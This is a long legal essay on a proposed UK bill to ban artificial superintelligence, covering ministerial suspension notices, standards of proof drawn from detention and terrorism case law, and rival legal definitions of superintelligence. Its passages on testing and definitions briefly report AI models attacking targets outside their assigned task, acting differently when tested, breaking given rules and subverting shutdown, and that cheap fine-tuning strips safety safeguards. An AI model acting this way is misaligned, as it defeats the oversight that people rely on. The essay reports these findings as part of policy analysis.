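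Regulation 18B of the wartime defence regulations allowed the Home Secretary to detain people. The first version, from September 1939, applied if the minister was "satisfied" that detention was necessary. MPs objected, and the government changed the wording so that the minister needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had recently been concerned in acts prejudicial to public safety. In 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, detained a businessman, Robert Liversidge, under the regulation, and Liversidge sued for false imprisonment. Kiefel (2017), then Chief Justice of Australia, recounted in a speech that Anderson said in his defence only that he believed Liversidge to have hostile associations, and that Liversidge asked for the grounds of that belief.

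In *Liversidge v Anderson*, four of the five judges in the House of Lords refused to make the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, give his grounds for detaining Robert Liversidge. The Spectator (1941) reported the leading judgment as holding that the regulation required only good faith and an honest belief. On that reading, it made no difference that MPs had got the wording changed in 1939 to require "reasonable cause to believe". Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that having reasonable cause is a matter of fact and is different from thinking one has it.

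The House of Lords eventually adopted Lord Atkin's view in *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte Rossminster* (1980). In July 1979 tax officers had searched the premises of Rossminster, a company that sold tax avoidance schemes, under a statute that let them take anything they had "reasonable cause to believe" might be evidence of fraud. The Lords held that a court could decide whether the officers in fact had such cause, and Lord Diplock said that the *Liversidge* majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". Court review is much less useful to someone who cannot get at the facts, and Rossminster still lost because the judges could not conclude from the written evidence that the officers had lacked reasonable cause.

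A court could therefore require the Home Secretary to show what the belief about a developer rested on. The Home Secretary would need both to hold the belief sincerely and to have good evidence for it. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that a constable can base a suspicion on what colleagues say at a briefing, but not on a bare order to make an arrest. Similarly, a Home Secretary who read and accepted an assessment by the AI Security Institute would hold their own belief, but one who signed a notice only because the Prime Minister wanted it would not.

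Officials can normally take decisions in a minister's name, so an official's belief may be enough in place of the Home Secretary's own, though this is uncertain for a power as drastic as the one in clause 26. In *R v Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order detaining him. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating in the bill who must hold the belief.

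### How Parliament has chosen the standard

In 2006 the Treasury made an order under the United Nations Act 1946 that let it freeze a person's assets if it had reasonable grounds for suspecting that the person was, or might be, involved in terrorism. It froze the assets of several men and told one of them that it could not give him details because the information was sensitive. He could not use his own money, and nobody who knew of the freeze could give him any. One appeal judge called people in this position "effectively prisoners of the state".

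*Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010) concerned whether the Treasury had the power to make an order covering people who were only suspected of terrorism. The Security Council resolution behind the order referred to people who "commit, or attempt to commit" terrorist acts. Lord Hope reasoned that by adding suspects, the Treasury had interfered with basic rights without clear authority from Parliament. The United Nations Act 1946 allowed ministers to make such orders without a parliamentary vote, and nothing in that year's debates suggested that MPs had expected them to be used against individuals in Britain. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the order.

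The judgment left Parliament free to authorise freezing on suspicion, provided it did so in clear words. The Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010 let the Treasury freeze assets for up to 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but required reasonable belief for a longer freeze. The Treasury could not start a second 30-day freeze on substantially the same evidence. Parliament later replaced that scheme with the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which requires only reasonable grounds to suspect and sets no 30-day limit.

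Parliament has both raised and lowered the standard for restricting terrorism suspects. Control orders, introduced in 2005, could limit where a person lived and whom they met, and they required reasonable grounds for suspecting involvement in terrorism. The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* replaced them and required the Home Secretary to "reasonably believe" in that involvement. The government's notes to the Act call this "a higher test".

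Parliament raised the standard again in February 2015. The amendment, reproduced in Better Regulation's *TPIMs* (2015), replaced "reasonably believes" with "is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities". That wording lasted until 29 June 2021, when a new version replaced it, according to the official text of the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, Section 3*. The Home Secretary again needs only to "reasonably believe". The government had first proposed reasonable suspicion, but accepted reasonable belief after opposition in the House of Lords.

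Only the condition about the suspect's own conduct changed in 2015. The Home Secretary still only had to "reasonably consider" that the measures were necessary to protect the public from terrorism. For six years, British law therefore required more certainty about past conduct than about future risk. Clause 26 could do the same by requiring proof of the contravention on the balance of probabilities but only reasonable belief in the danger.

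### How far judges defer to ministers

Judges are cautious about overruling a Home Secretary on national security. In 1998 the Home Secretary decided to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion in Oldham, on the ground that he supported terrorism in the Indian subcontinent. A specialist tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, considered the allegations of recruitment, fundraising and sponsorship separately, found none of them proved to a high standard, and allowed his appeal.

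The House of Lords rejected this approach because the case concerned a future danger, and several weak pieces of evidence can together show a danger that none of them shows alone. The judges disagreed about how past acts should be proved. Lord Slynn thought it only fair that specific acts should be proved on the balance of probabilities, even if the prediction based on them could not be proved to that standard. Lord Hoffmann would have asked only whether the minister's opinion had a factual basis and was one that a reasonable minister could hold.

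In *Begum* (2021), the case of a woman who had left London as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State, the UK Supreme Court adopted Lord Hoffmann's approach and criticised the Court of Appeal for preferring its own view of national security to the Home Secretary's without any relevant evidence. Green (2021), in *In this country amid the clash of arms*, called the decision illiberal and compared it to *Liversidge*. The comparison is too harsh on one point, because the *Liversidge* majority would not look at the minister's grounds at all, whereas after *Begum* a court can still overturn a decision made without evidence.

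The UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) explains how this standard works. U3 had lived in territory held by Islamic State, and the Home Secretary had removed her British citizenship because she was considered a danger. Lord Reed asked what would follow if a tribunal thought she had probably never been to Syria. He said the Home Secretary could still win, because a significant possibility that someone is a terrorist can justify action. But the decision would fall if it depended on her having been in Syria and there was "no real possibility" that she had.

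Lord Reed gave two reasons for attaching "very considerable weight" to the minister's assessment. Ministers have the advice of intelligence officers, who can assess a secret source better than a court can. Ministers also answer to Parliament and the electorate if they get it wrong. Lord Reed said that these conclusions came from ordinary legal principles, so they could apply well beyond immigration. A Home Secretary defending a suspension notice would cite them, since the bill defines ASI as a threat to national security.

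The first reason is weaker for AI. The AI Security Institute has experienced testers, but a laboratory's own engineers will often know more about a particular model than anyone in government. Much of the evidence will be test scores and training records, which independent experts can check, rather than the word of an informer. Judges would have even less reason to defer on the contravention, because officials have no special insight into questions such as whether a company submitted a form on time.

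A developer could also point out that the citizenship law in *U3* required the Home Secretary only to be "satisfied", while clause 26 contains the word "reasonably". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB* (2006), a control order case, the Court of Appeal held that judges must decide for themselves whether the facts amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion, and should defer to the minister mainly on what restrictions the danger called for. Courts that followed *MB* would examine the grounds for the belief themselves, whereas under *U3* the developer would have to show that no reasonable minister could have held it. The wording in *MB* is closer to clause 26, but the case concerned an individual's liberty, and judges may be less protective of a company's training run.

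### Where the evidence would come from

Compute returns would give the Home Secretary only a rough idea of what a developer was doing. Suppose a cloud provider's return shows that one customer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Officials could calculate that the customer can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but not whether it was training one large model, training a hundred small ones or answering questions from the public. The provider's record of the customer's purpose might not tell them either, since a customer can describe almost anything as "research". Compute records can help support a belief about a developer, but they would seldom be enough to justify one on their own.

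Inspections would provide much better evidence. Under clause 25 an inspector can require access to an AI system and have experts test it. The inspector can also forbid the company from watching the test or keeping its detailed results, presumably so that the company cannot train its next model to pass. The minister may then disclose only high-level conclusions. This protects the test, but the company could be suspended without ever seeing the strongest evidence against it, which makes a fair hearing harder. A low score would also need careful interpretation, because testers sometimes miss a skill that a model has.

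ControlAI's draft lets ministers set test scores or other indicators that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement in a precursor skill. A score above the threshold would give the Home Secretary a ground for belief, which the developer could contest with its own evidence. The improvement alone would not be a breach, because clause 13 requires precautions but does not limit a model's skills.

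Insiders could explain what the scores don't show, such as why the company ran an experiment or whether managers had ignored a warning. The bill gives the Home Secretary six months from Royal Assent to make regulations for a whistleblowing scheme, with anonymous channels, immunity for people who acted in good faith, and criminal penalties for retaliation. Anonymity encourages people to come forward but makes it harder to find out how they know what they report. A separate scheme would reduce the liability of anyone who helped expose another person's offence before coming under investigation. This could bring in valuable evidence from business partners and former executives, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate.

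Many developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. An admission in the card that the model is dangerous is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to overstate the danger of its own product. A reassuring card deserves less weight, since the company chose the tests. System cards usually appear at release, too late to help a minister decide whether to stop the training.

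### A leaked evaluation

Suppose the regulations are in force and someone anonymously sends the Home Office four pages from a British laboratory's internal evaluation. According to the pages, the laboratory's last model broke into 6 of 50 simulated company networks without human help, and a model still in training broke into 31.

If the pages look genuine but nobody has confirmed them, the Home Secretary has grounds to suspect that the laboratory is recklessly developing a dangerous skill or has skipped the precautions that clause 13 requires. But the laboratory may also have followed every precaution and been surprised by the result. The Home Secretary could send in inspectors and order the laboratory to preserve its training records, but could not yet reasonably believe that it had broken the law.

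Now suppose that the inspectors run their own test and the model breaks into 28 of the 50 networks. The training records show that engineers rewarded the model each time it got into a system. Clause 13 requires the regulations to include measures against rewarding this kind of behaviour, so the Home Secretary could reasonably believe that the laboratory had contravened them. If the records also showed that three more months of the same training were planned, the Home Secretary would have a solid basis for believing that continuing it was dangerous, subject to what "material risk" means. The laboratory might reply that it was building a tool to find weaknesses before criminals did. That could matter at a trial, but it would not make the Home Secretary's belief unreasonable.

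A case between these two is harder. An engineer who has worked on the project confirms the pages and describes the rewards, but the inspectors have not yet arrived. Some reasonable ministers would believe the engineer and others would want to wait for the test. A court would probably uphold a notice, particularly if the laboratory had refused to answer questions.

Other evidence would not justify even suspicion. An anonymous post claiming that the model "can hack anything" would contain nothing a minister could assess. A genuine document showing a rise from 6 networks to 8 would not help much either, because chance could easily produce a difference that small. If human testers had chosen each step of the 31 break-ins, the score would be little evidence that the model could hack independently, which the bill's definition requires.

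The example also shows a difference between the two conditions of clause 26. For the second, the Home Secretary must believe only that there is a material risk, and a risk is a possibility. In *U3*, the UK Supreme Court repeated an illustration from an older case. Officials in 1940 receive five unconfirmed reports of approaching aircraft. They cannot say that any one report is probably true, but they can be confident that there is a risk of an air raid, and they sound the warning. In the same way, the four leaked pages might justify a firm belief in a risk before anyone had confirmed them. Evidence that supports only a suspicion about the facts can support a belief about the danger. Whether the standard is suspicion or belief therefore matters mostly for the first condition, the contravention, which a late compute return is enough to satisfy.

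A court hearing a judicial review would generally look only at what the minister knew when giving the notice. Suppose the minister relied on some pages and an engineer's story that later turned out to be a hoax by a rival company. The notice could still have been lawful when the minister gave it, but it would be very hard to justify keeping it in force once the hoax was discovered.

### Whether the standard is too low

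A developer could lose a very large sum and fall behind its competitors because of a suspension notice based on a mistaken belief. The history of terrorism measures suggests that the bill could set a higher standard than reasonable belief. For six years, the Home Secretary could restrict a suspect only if satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the suspect had been involved in terrorism, and the power remained in place. A company's conduct should often be easier to prove than a terrorist's because it leaves records.

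The best argument for a standard below 50% is that a laboratory wrongly stopped loses time and money, while a dangerous project wrongly allowed to continue could do permanent damage. If the second mistake would be nine times as harmful as the first, it makes sense to act on any probability above 10%. Requiring a probability above 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Lord Slynn made a similar argument in *Rehman*, where he wrote that ministers need not wait for a direct attack on the country before acting. A developer also holds most of the evidence about its own work, so a high standard would give it a reason to keep poor records.

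However, this argument sets no minimum probability. If the feared outcome is the end of human control over AI, the harm would be so great that the same arithmetic would justify a halt on a probability of one in a million, or on a guess. The need for objective grounds prevents this. Lord Reed wrote in *U3* that a risk assessment still needs a basis in objective evidence, even though a mistake about terrorism "could have catastrophic consequences".

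Reasonable belief is a sensible standard for the danger, because nobody can prove what an unfinished model will lead to. It is harder to defend for a contravention that has already happened. Inspectors with access to the training records can usually establish, for example, whether engineers rewarded a model for breaking into networks. Once an inspection had taken place, requiring the government to prove the contravention on the balance of probabilities would therefore add little burden. Before an inspection, officials could halt the work for a short period on reasonable suspicion, like the 30-day freeze in the 2010 Act, while they looked for evidence.

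Clause 26 uses the standard of reasonable belief, which is already enough to restrict where a terrorism suspect lives. Supporters of the bill could argue that a company can hardly claim more protection than a person. But the Home Secretary needs a court's permission before imposing those restrictions, except in urgent cases, and clause 26 has no such check. A mistaken belief could therefore stop a laboratory's work before a judge had seen the evidence.

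## Defining artificial superintelligence in law

The Home Secretary must believe that an activity risks contributing to "an ASI system" before giving a suspension notice, so the definition of that term limits the power. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that people were still debating how to define superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Legislators in London and Washington have mainly proposed definitions that either compare an AI system with the human mind or depend on whether the state could still stop it.

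### Comparisons with the human mind

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard. It usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence surpasses it, as Roll Call explained in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

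Neither artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor artificial superintelligence has an agreed test. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) proposes one for AGI that compares a model with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The test cannot identify a superintelligence, because its scale stops at the level of the educated adult. The scores show how uneven a model's abilities can be, which is a problem for any law that refers to human performance as a whole.

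The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, uses a comparison of this kind. Its sponsors define superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", Common Dreams reported. An AI system would also qualify if it had "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", for example by overthrowing the federal government. Because either test is enough, the Act would cover a system that outperformed humans in most domains even if it were harmless, and a dangerous system even if it performed poorly in most domains. Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

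Aspen Digital's handbook of AI definitions, *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), warns that changing a few words can substantially alter what a law covers. Three weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar published a summary with a broader definition than the bill's. That summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that people could easily modify to reach that level. Matching humans is what most people mean by AGI. Sanders announced the proposal on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's definition, the ban could therefore have covered a product launched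 the same day.

Even the second wording doesn't specify which humans an AI should be compared with. A model might do better than a typical adult at law, medicine and programming but worse than the best specialist in each. The word "most" also can't be applied consistently without a list of domains. Someone who counted mathematics as one domain, alongside manual planning, memory and social judgement, could get a different answer from someone who divided mathematics into ten.

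The sponsors' other accounts of the bill add some uncertainty about the definition. The Associated Press saw the bill before its introduction. Its report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Those words would exclude a system that could only advise someone else. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, adds AI with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". That probably refers to a separate part of the bill, since Roll Call reports that the bill also bans certain "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans.

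The definition of superintelligence in an older Senate bill, S. 2938, includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary by Congress Docket. A model that outperformed every scientist but only answered questions one at a time would probably fall outside this definition.

In September, President Trump ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, as Common Dreams reported. American officials could end up using the term for an ordinary chatbot, so any statute banning superintelligence will need its own definition.

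### Power over the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an ASI system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it has the capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities as they carry out their functions. These authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and police forces. The clause does not mention human intelligence. Parliament, the courts and the Bank of England are not on the list, so a system that could ruin the banks would qualify only if it could also defeat or get round one of the four listed authorities.

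Clause 3 contains nearly all the limits on the definition, because clause 2 defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A spam filter that learns from new messages would meet that test.

Reports of the bill after its introduction differ slightly from the copy that circulated in May. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes clause 3 with "capability" where the May copy has "capabilities". This makes no practical difference because, under the Interpretation Act 1978, singular words in a statute normally include the plural, and plural words include the singular. The same rule matters more for the list of authorities. Unless a court found a contrary intention, a system that could defeat one police force might be enough if the damage to national security was serious.

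Sobel's shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has a narrower definition. According to ControlAI, it covers AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means a system must be able to do all three. Clause 3 mentions neither autonomy nor international stability, although Sobel sponsors both texts.

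Definitions based on power have the advantage of addressing what legislators fear. A system could be superhuman at proving theorems and threaten nobody, while one with much narrower abilities could paralyse a government. However, whether a system meets such a definition depends partly on the defenders. If the police replaced their old computers, a system that could have disabled the force last year might no longer be an ASI system, even if it had not changed. A developer cannot easily allow for this, because the state keeps the weaknesses of its defences secret.

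### Five hard cases

The table applies three of the definitions to systems near the boundary. For the American bill it uses the sponsors' wording of 23 September.

| AI system | Clause 3 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Shutdown amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow hacking system that can disable police networks | Yes, if the damage to UK security could be serious | No, unless it could disempower humanity | Only if it is autonomous, escapes oversight and could upend international stability |
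| A foreign state's military system | Yes, if it can defeat British forces | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity | No, if it cannot escape its commanders' control |
| A model that is dangerous only without its safeguards | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A very able scientific model with no access to the outside world | Probably not | Only if it exceeds humans in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
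| Many weak agents acting together | Yes, if a court treats them as one system and they are powerful enough together | Depends on whether they count as one AI | Possibly, since it refers to "systems" |

Clause 3 would cover the hacking system even if it could do nothing except shut down emergency dispatch, police radio and criminal records across Britain. Officers could not do much of their job without receiving emergency calls, and a week of that during riots could seriously damage national security. The clause probably would not cover a system that could only disable a small police force's email for an afternoon.

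The hacking system would count as a superintelligence even if a criminal directed it at every step. Clause 5 requires that the AI can exercise a precursor skill, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, independently, but clause 3 has no such requirement. An AI system could therefore be a superintelligence in law without having any precursor skill, which the drafters can hardly have intended. A court might use the word "superintelligence" to avoid this result. In *MacDonald v Dextra Accessories* (2005), Lord Hoffmann said that if a statutory definition is ambiguous, the term that Parliament chose to define can help to show what the definition means. But clause 3 is not obviously ambiguous on this point, because it does not mention autonomy.

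A foreign military system raises the same problem. Clause 3 would cover a weapon that obeys its commanders, although Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon for a country to wield. Suppose a foreign army has software that steers thousands of drones, adapts to British air defences and does exactly what its commanders order. If it could overwhelm those defences, it would be an ASI system. British law could do little about the foreign army, but a British company building similar software for the Ministry of Defence would risk breaking the ban on developing ASI, because software that can defeat an enemy's air defences may well be able to defeat Britain's too. The ban applies to the Crown and has no exemption for defence work. The ministry could argue that the software is no threat to Britain while British officers control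 it, but "can" refers to what a system is able to do, whoever controls it.

The natural reading of "can" in clause 3 is that a model retains a capability even while a safeguard blocks it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs (classifiers) to block harmful questions and answers. A model that refuses to attack a police network may still be able to do so. Safeguards can also be easy to remove. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) describes how further training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is long out of date, but anyone who has a copy of a newer model's weights can still attempt the same thing.

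That reading would go too far if removing the safeguards took experts a year. The Firearms Act 1982 addresses a similar problem by treating an imitation gun as readily convertible into a real one if someone without special skill could convert it with ordinary household tools. Sanders and Casar's first wording similarly covered AI that people could easily modify. Clause 3 would be clearer with a rule of this kind, although there is no standard set of tools for altering AI models.

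The scientific model is harder to classify. Suppose it runs on isolated computers and gives written answers to a few researchers. It might design a new virus, but it could not release one. Because clause 3 refers to the system's own capabilities to defeat the authorities, the model would probably fall outside the definition unless it could manipulate the researchers into acting for it. If somebody then gave it internet access and control of a laboratory, it might become an ASI system within hours, without further training. The Home Secretary might therefore most want to stop people from connecting the model to outside tools.

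Finally, a thousand AI agents might each be unable to do much damage alone, but together be able to find a weakness, break in, hide their tracks and keep officials busy with false alarms. The scenario is plausible, since Mondaq describes the Hugging Face attack as the work of a combination of OpenAI's models. If one company runs the agents with shared instructions, a court could readily treat them as one system. Agents from different companies that began to cooperate without anyone planning it would be a harder case, because no single company would have developed them all. Clause 35 of ControlAI's draft requires an annual report to cover the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", but clause 3 has no similar wording.

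### Whether a current model qualifies

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reached that level if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Later in September the AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In some simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task without being told to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

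These findings make the question serious, but they do not show that Astra meets clause 3. Breaking into a computer is much easier than stopping the police or the army from functioning. Police officers can switch to telephones and paper, get help from neighbouring forces and restore their systems from backups. An attacker would have to overcome these measures for long enough to cause serious damage. The Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence, because the agents hacked a private company and people discovered and contained the attack.

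An undated House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, although some had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities needed to do so. That assessment may predate the summer of 2026. But on 30 November, Burnham still described the AI Security Institute's warning as being about what AI could do in the future. If the institute believed an existing model could defeat the British state, the Prime Minister would presumably not have responded with voluntary evaluations.

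Current models therefore probably do not qualify, but the wording makes this less certain than it should be. A prosecutor could argue that one police force is enough, that getting past it unnoticed counts as "circumventing" it, and that the court should ignore the safeguards. On that reading, a model that could secretly alter the intelligence records of a large force might already be an ASI system, and anyone who intentionally operated it would face up to life imprisonment under clause 9. The courts would be reluctant to read a criminal offence so broadly, but the drafters could have ruled this reading out.

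It is also unclear whether Astra meets the American cognitive test. Astra could be superhuman in most domains if the list consisted of examinations, but fall well short of that if the list included learning a job over several months. Brockman's suggestion that Astra might qualify as AGI does not show that it meets the test, because the second version of the bill requires AI to exceed humans, while AGI need only match them. His company also has a commercial reason to describe its product as impressive.

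### Judging progress towards something unknown

A suspension notice does not require an ASI system to exist, so the Home Secretary must judge progress towards something nobody has observed.

Sanders and Casar compare their criminal penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but progress towards a nuclear weapon is much easier to measure than progress towards superintelligence. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and bomb makers usually want about 90%. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 20% knows that roughly nine-tenths of the enrichment work is already done, because physicists know what a weapon requires. Nobody can make the same calculation for a half-trained AI model. Its hacking score may have doubled since the last version, but there is no agreed score at which a model could defeat the state, and more training might not make it capable of that.

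Forecasts do not help much in judging when a system might meet clause 3. In February 2026 the government minister Lord Leong told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but that prediction only compares AI with humans. A model could outperform people at most office work while the armed forces could still shut it down, or a specialised cyber system could become dangerous sooner.

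Testing also has limits. Evaluators can build a copy of a police network and see whether a model breaks in, but they cannot safely let it try to disable the real police. Even a realistic simulation would leave out most of what people do in an emergency. A very capable model might also behave differently during testing, so officials might have the least reliable evidence about the models that worry them most. According to Mondaq, the AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes pursue tasks outside their instructions or break rules they were given, and has warned that this could become harder to detect as models improve.

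In practice the Home Secretary would have to rely on substitutes, such as gains in precursor skills like hacking and persuasion. That is sensible, but experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether such gains bring anyone closer to a system that could defeat the state. Under a standard of reasonable belief, their disagreement would tend to favour the Home Secretary.

### Whether the term is too vague

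Opponents can argue that nobody should go to prison over a word without a settled meaning. They can cite *R v Rimmington* (2005), in which the House of Lords held that a criminal offence must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids before they act. An engineer who improves a model's programming ability has no obvious way to know whether the result could "circumvent" the intelligence services, particularly as the services' defences are secret.

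Supporters can reply that statutes often define a danger by its effects. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 restricts substances "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. Parliament chose this approach because chemists kept evading bans by slightly changing the banned molecule. Developers could evade a list of dangerous AI designs just as easily. A definition based on effects would also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

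The comparison is imperfect because drugs are easier to assess than AI. A laboratory can test whether a powder affects the nervous system, and people had already taken many of the drugs in question. Parliament has, however, replaced a vague term with a measurable one before. For decades, British law defined a firearm partly by whether it was "lethal" and left the courts to decide what that meant. Since 2017 the test has been whether a barrelled weapon can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy. Parliament could make a similar change for AI if researchers found a reliable measurement, but for now it would have to legislate without one.

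Parliament has regulated a technology early in the past. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, decades before scientists could keep embryos alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. This precedent is a good argument for regulating superintelligence before it arrives. However, embryologists can check compliance with the 14-day limit by counting days, and clause 3 contains no limit that is as easy to check.

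Vagueness is a bigger problem for the criminal offences than for a suspension notice. A developer accused of recklessly developing ASI might learn only at trial what the term covered. A developer who received a notice would know which activity to stop, and a jury trying them for disobeying it would not have to decide what counts as ASI. The notice would still be unfair in that the developer could not have predicted it.

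Redrafting clause 3 could remove some of the uncertainty. The clause could require that a system be able to act without meaningful human control, wording that clause 5 already uses for precursor skills. This would exclude criminals' hacking tools and military systems that obey their operators, which computer misuse, export control and defence laws can deal with. The clause could also state whether evaluators should test a model with its safeguards on or off, and whether the ability to defeat one police force is enough to meet the definition. These changes would make it clearer to developers what the law forbids, but the Home Secretary would still have to guess how far a particular training run was from producing a prohibited system.

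## Which activities contribute to superintelligence

Clause 26 applies when continuing an activity creates a material risk of "contributing to the development of an ASI system", but the bill does not define "contributing". This is the hardest phrase in the clause to interpret, because almost anything that improves AI in general could help someone build a superintelligence.

A single neural network learns programming, chemistry and conversation, largely from the same data and on the same chips, and a change that helps it learn faster usually helps with all three. A better chip, a cleaner collection of textbooks or a program that spreads training across more machines could therefore bring superintelligence closer, if it is possible, but could just as easily lead to a better translation service.

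Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its model Claude, describes most progress in AI as incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. If superintelligence came about this way, it would result from thousands of small improvements, few of which would have looked decisive at the time.

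Clause 26 does not set a minimum size for a contribution. It applies "material" to the risk, whereas clause 4 refers to a process that "materially contributes" to ASI. A court could infer that the drafters knew how to exclude trivial contributions and chose not to in clause 26. That inference would not settle how probable the contribution must be.

### The three kinds of precursor

Clauses 4 to 6 offer more guidance. They describe precursor resources, skills and accelerants, none of which counts until ministers specify it in regulations.

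A resource must be a measurable and essential input to a process that materially contributes to ASI. For compute, ControlAI's draft counts only chips "designed or configured primarily" to speed up AI work. An office laptop would not normally count, but a warehouse of gaming graphics cards wired together to train models probably would. Ministers could add electricity or training data without a vote in Parliament, but adding a skill or an accelerant would require the approval of both Houses.

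A capability counts as a skill if people can reasonably regard its growth as a sign that ASI is near. The AI system must be able to use the skill without meaningful human control, although people may still supply resources or access at its direction. Some of the four compulsory skills are close to ordinary commercial aims. For example, an AI system that ran an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers would have the skill of acquiring money. Human manipulation has a narrower definition. The AI must be able to lead people into seriously harmful actions, which do not include expressing an opinion.

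Clause 14 is awkwardly worded because it bans activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant, which is a research objective rather than an activity. A court would presumably read it as banning work that pursues the objective.

### From precursors to a working test

Clause 7(2) connects skills and accelerants to the main offence of developing ASI. Work counts as designed to facilitate ASI if it is meant to materially improve a precursor skill, or if it fits the description of an accelerant. A team that trains a model to break into networks autonomously is therefore facilitating ASI, even if its members think superintelligence is impossible. The list does not include supplying compute, but it is not exhaustive.

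The presumption of substantial risk in clause 8(2) also covers unintended improvements, and work only "materially connected" with an improvement. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to repair faulty software and finds that it has also become much better at breaking into software. The presumption would apply, because both tasks start with finding a flaw. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project for defenders.

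Clause 13(4)(c) extends the precautions to harmless skills that can transfer to dangerous ones. Regulations must require developers to identify and manage abilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a precursor skill through shared techniques, knowledge or underlying competencies. For example, programming skills can transfer to hacking, and chemistry skills to weapons design.

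The clause's proper scope is hard to define. Planning a long task and learning from mistakes help with all four listed skills, so a strict minister could demand precautions for nearly every improvement to a general-purpose model. The clause requires developers to manage such abilities rather than abandon them, and the burden must be proportionate to the risk of improving a precursor skill. But a developer may be unable to improve a general-purpose model without also making it better at hacking.

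These provisions suggest a rough test, under which work contributes to superintelligence if it aims at or produces a real gain in a listed skill, or if it aims to let AI systems do AI research on their own.

### Whether the lists are complete

A developer could argue that only the listed skills and accelerants count as contributing to superintelligence. Parliament must approve any additions to the list, and that safeguard would do little if the Home Secretary could stop unlisted research by calling it a contribution. Developers also need to know in advance what might get their work stopped.

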